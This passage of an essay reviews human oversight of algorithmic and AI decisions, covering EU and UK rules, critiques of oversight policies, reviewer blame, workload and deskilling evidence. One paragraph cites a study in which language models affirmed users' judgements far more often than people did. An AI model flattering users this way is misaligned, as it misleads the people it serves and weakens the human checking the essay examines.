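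The test for Britain's intelligence services is weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer could have rejected the result but never looked at it.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In application since May 2018 |
| UK test of meaningful human involvement | Fully in force since 5 February 2026 |
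| AI Act, Article 14: uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Delayed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14: AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | Delayed from August 2027 to 2028 |

The delays come from an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, it took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first set of duties was due to start. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the new dates in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published its *Human oversight guideline* on applying Article 14, so McClune (2026) is a little unfair to complain in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that nobody explains how companies should comply. But none of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

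### Does oversight excuse bad tools?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks this gap makes such rules harmful. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could override the algorithm, and others required meaningful human input. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and that the policies then legitimise flawed tools because an agency can point to the reviewer instead of fixing or abandoning the algorithm.

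The first claim is too strong for some settings. The Allegheny hotline workers did not simply follow faulty scores, and the Colorado teams did better with a score they were free to ignore. For most of the laboratory tasks, though, Green is right that adding a reviewer does not make the result more accurate than the AI alone.

There is less evidence for the second claim. In a 2021 experiment in Japan, Naoko Aoki found that people initially trusted AI-written nursing-care plans more if they read that humans remained involved. So a reviewer can reassure the public even if the review doesn't work. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the same worry about hospitals. But this doesn't show that governments would abandon flawed tools if they could not promise human review. Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system fit Green's argument poorly on this point, because both governments removed most human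 checking and still went ahead.

Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that evidence supports the proposed oversight, before the public reviews and approves the plan. This is a better test than whether someone can intervene. The agency should also compare the tool with unaided officials, who make mistakes too. Colorado's trial is roughly the kind of evidence an agency could offer.

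### When the reviewer takes the blame

A reviewer who can't prevent an error may still be held responsible for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

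Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators took much of the blame. Hallsworth points out in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that a critical indicator had shown a valve as closed when it was stuck open.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a video on her phone, that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was plainly at fault, so a person can be a moral crumple zone without being innocent. But Uber had given her the kind of long monitoring job that Bainbridge had warned about.

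Blame can also shift from the reviewer to the recommendation. The judges in Albright's later work, for example, may have used a lenient recommendation to protect themselves from blame. Fear of blame may therefore lead reviewers either to defer to a recommendation or to override it defensively, depending on which mistake would look worse afterwards.

### Reasons to keep a person anyway

Defenders of human decision-makers can accept much of this criticism. *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance* separates three claims in favour of human reviewers: they may reduce error and bias, they can answer for decisions when software can't, and they can bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. The article concludes that the AI Act only partly puts these aims into practice.

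Some defenders of human review appeal to dignity, arguing that someone who may lose a child or their liberty should be heard by a person who can understand what that loss means, even if a program would decide slightly more accurately. Many people share this intuition. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an August 2026 survey in which Americans accepted a role for AI but did not want it to make the final decision. But lower accuracy also harms people. If human judges wrongly detain five more defendants in every hundred than a program would, those five might reasonably prefer the program. The dignity argument is most convincing when a human decision is nearly as accurate or when the person affected can choose it, as a right to request human intervention allows.

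The argument from appeal is stronger, and accuracy gives it some support. The reviewer described earlier caught 70% of errors and falsely doubted 5% of right answers, and most of their alarms were false because errors were rare. If people appeal mainly when something has gone wrong, 20 of 100 appealed decisions might be errors. The same reviewer would then raise 14 correct alarms and 4 false ones, so about 78% of the alarms would be correct. The person appealing can also supply facts the program never had. But appeals don't help people who pay a false debt without complaining, and a successful appeal may leave the faulty rule in place.

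Holding reviewers accountable for decisions they can't control makes them the crumple zone that Elish describes, taking the blame for the system's failures. A doctor who examined a patient and chose to depart from a program's advice can explain that choice, but someone who approved the output because the queue was long can't explain much. The argument from dignity has the same weakness, since a hearing means little if the official always follows the score. Both arguments can justify a less accurate decision-maker, but not one who has no time to listen or no power to change the result.

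### Oversight as a relationship between people

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the law concentrates too much on one person and one machine. Banks draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through interactions with other people. If that is right, an employer can't get good oversight just by hiring a skilled reviewer and sitting them alone at a screen.

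Banks first considers how AI may affect relationships between the professionals who use it. A risk score that looks certain or a convincing paragraph may discourage them from asking for a colleague's view of the case. Chatbots may make this worse by agreeing too readily. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. However, that study is about how chatbots respond to users, and doesn't show that hospital staff stop consulting one another.

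Professionals also need contact with developers, who may not know how the work is done in practice. Professionals can help correct datasets, monitor models and explain where a tool conflicts with their profession's values. Banks also includes relationships with the people affected by the decisions. Emotional skill seems most likely to help in these relationships, since a claimant may tell a sympathetic official something that the form did not cover.

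The theory fits several of the cases. Colorado's workers had to persuade one another, while Robodebt staff noticed errors but could not get managers to listen. But colleagues can share a mistake, as several senior officers did when West Midlands Police approved a report that included an invented football match. Banks gives good reasons to study how colleagues talk about the machine but does not test whether they would catch more errors if they talked more.

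### Time, authority and strain

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months after a computer system flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete and said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine tests. A doctor can't open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so even a perceptive doctor has little chance of catching the system's mistakes.

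Such figures are rare. Steffens testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives that nurses report too little time and staffing under systems that manage their work. The testimony is evidence that the complaint exists, but it doesn't measure how many errors result. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), recommends enough time for review, fair working conditions and training. This advice is reasonable, but a manager can't use it to work out whether a reviewer can handle 10 cases an hour or 50.

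Surveys suggest that office workers check AI output unevenly. In Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, 35% of more than 1,000 employed Americans said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it, while 40% said they always did. In Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey of 1,106 American workers, respondents used 66% of outputs unchanged or with minor revisions. Epoch AI notes that the amount of editing does not directly measure quality. A worker may leave a draft alone because it is good or because they didn't read it.

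Other surveys add less. Connext Global (2026) found that 64% of 1,000 American AI users expected the need for human checking to grow, but the company sells staffing and so profits from that belief. Sandle (2026), in *Checking, checking*, uses survey findings to warn organisations against treating human oversight as a guaranteed safeguard, a warning the experiments already support. Before relying on the survey itself, readers would need to know who answered it, how they were recruited and whether it measured errors or only opinions.

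A reviewer with enough time still needs authority. ISACA's *AI pulse poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) surveyed more than 3,400 specialists in fields such as auditing and cybersecurity. It reports limited human oversight of AI decisions and difficulty in halting AI systems. The specialists should know more about their employers' systems than most office workers do, but they too were reporting what they believed.

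Employers can also punish disagreement. In McClune's opinion, workplaces penalise the person whom the law expects to override the system. A 2023 investigation by the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, part of the insurer UnitedHealth, set its case managers a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. If the algorithm predicted 20 days on average, an average of five extra hours would exceed the limit. UnitedHealth said the tool was only a guide and did not decide coverage. If STAT's account is right, employees had a strong reason to stay silent even when they recognised that a patient needed longer.

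The work can also be distressing. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American content moderators, who said that reviewing violent and abusive posts had damaged their mental health. Hospital work is less extreme, but van Voorst found in discussions with 121 clinicians that responsibility for algorithms' decisions fell unevenly and added to professional strain (*Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*). Someone who feels other people's distress keenly might notice more but also burn out sooner. Neither the settlement nor the discussions show whether strained reviewers miss more errors.

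### Do people lose the skills they need?

Even a well-treated reviewer may get worse at the work if the AI does most of it. *The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) warns about lost practice much as Bainbridge did in 1983, but direct evidence from modern AI is recent.

The best-known study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. According to Sánchez, it compared colonoscopies done *without* AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI for other examinations. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

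This is worrying because missed adenomas can harm patients. But the researchers used existing records and did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over many years. The doctors may instead have become less attentive without the AI's prompts, which would be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

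A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
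|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from those at the start. However, the interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, which is close to the Polish result. The less experienced doctors also had more practice by the end, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

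The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors still had AI for some patients, whereas the Norwegians had it removed. Switching between working with and without AI might teach a doctor to wait for prompts even when the AI is off. The experienced Norwegians had gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. Together the studies show that harm to unaided performance is possible, but not that it is usual.

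Newer AI agents could make it harder for people to stay in practice, because the agents plan and carry out many steps on their own. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes checking an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens and steering it along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on research in several fields, argues that current designs make this oversight difficult and that long use of AI also weakens the thinking that oversight requires. The colonoscopy results are a reason to take the claim about weakened thinking seriously, but they don't settle it.

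### Which working conditions have evidence behind them

The support for particular working conditions varies from a field trial to simple arithmetic.

| Condition | Finding behind it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Give reviewers information the program lacks, and tell them what it lacks | Colorado teams heard a new allegation that the score left out, and children fared better when teams had both | The trial varied access to the score, not to the allegation |
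| Keep independent access to the original records | Allegheny workers could consult correct records when the displayed score was wrong | They may have given the score little weight anyway |
| Keep a reviewer's first judgement, and send disagreements to someone else | Participants in the heart-sound experiment often abandoned right answers to agree with the AI | That experiment did not test a second reviewer |
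| Do not penalise people for the number of their overrides | Some Allegheny workers said they followed scores against their own judgement because they felt watched | Nobody knows how often their own judgement was right |
| Let someone stop the rule as well as correct single cases | Robodebt continued after tribunals ruled against its method | Managers must still decide which warnings to believe |
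| Check a random sample of outputs | About 18 of 20 randomly chosen Michigan fraud findings would have been wrong | A small sample would miss rare errors |

Several popular recommendations have weaker evidence. The trial of doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course had no untrained group, so it couldn't show whether the training helped. Stop buttons are useful in principle, but having one doesn't show that staff can recognise when to press it. Regular work without AI may protect skills, though neither colonoscopy study compared doctors who had such practice with doctors who did not. The case for choosing reviewers by their emotional intelligence is weaker still, because it has not been directly tested.

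An employer could fairly easily gather the missing evidence about time. It could randomly assign reviewers lighter or heavier caseloads, include a safe set of test cases that mixes known right and wrong outputs, and count both the errors reviewers correct and the right answers they make wrong.
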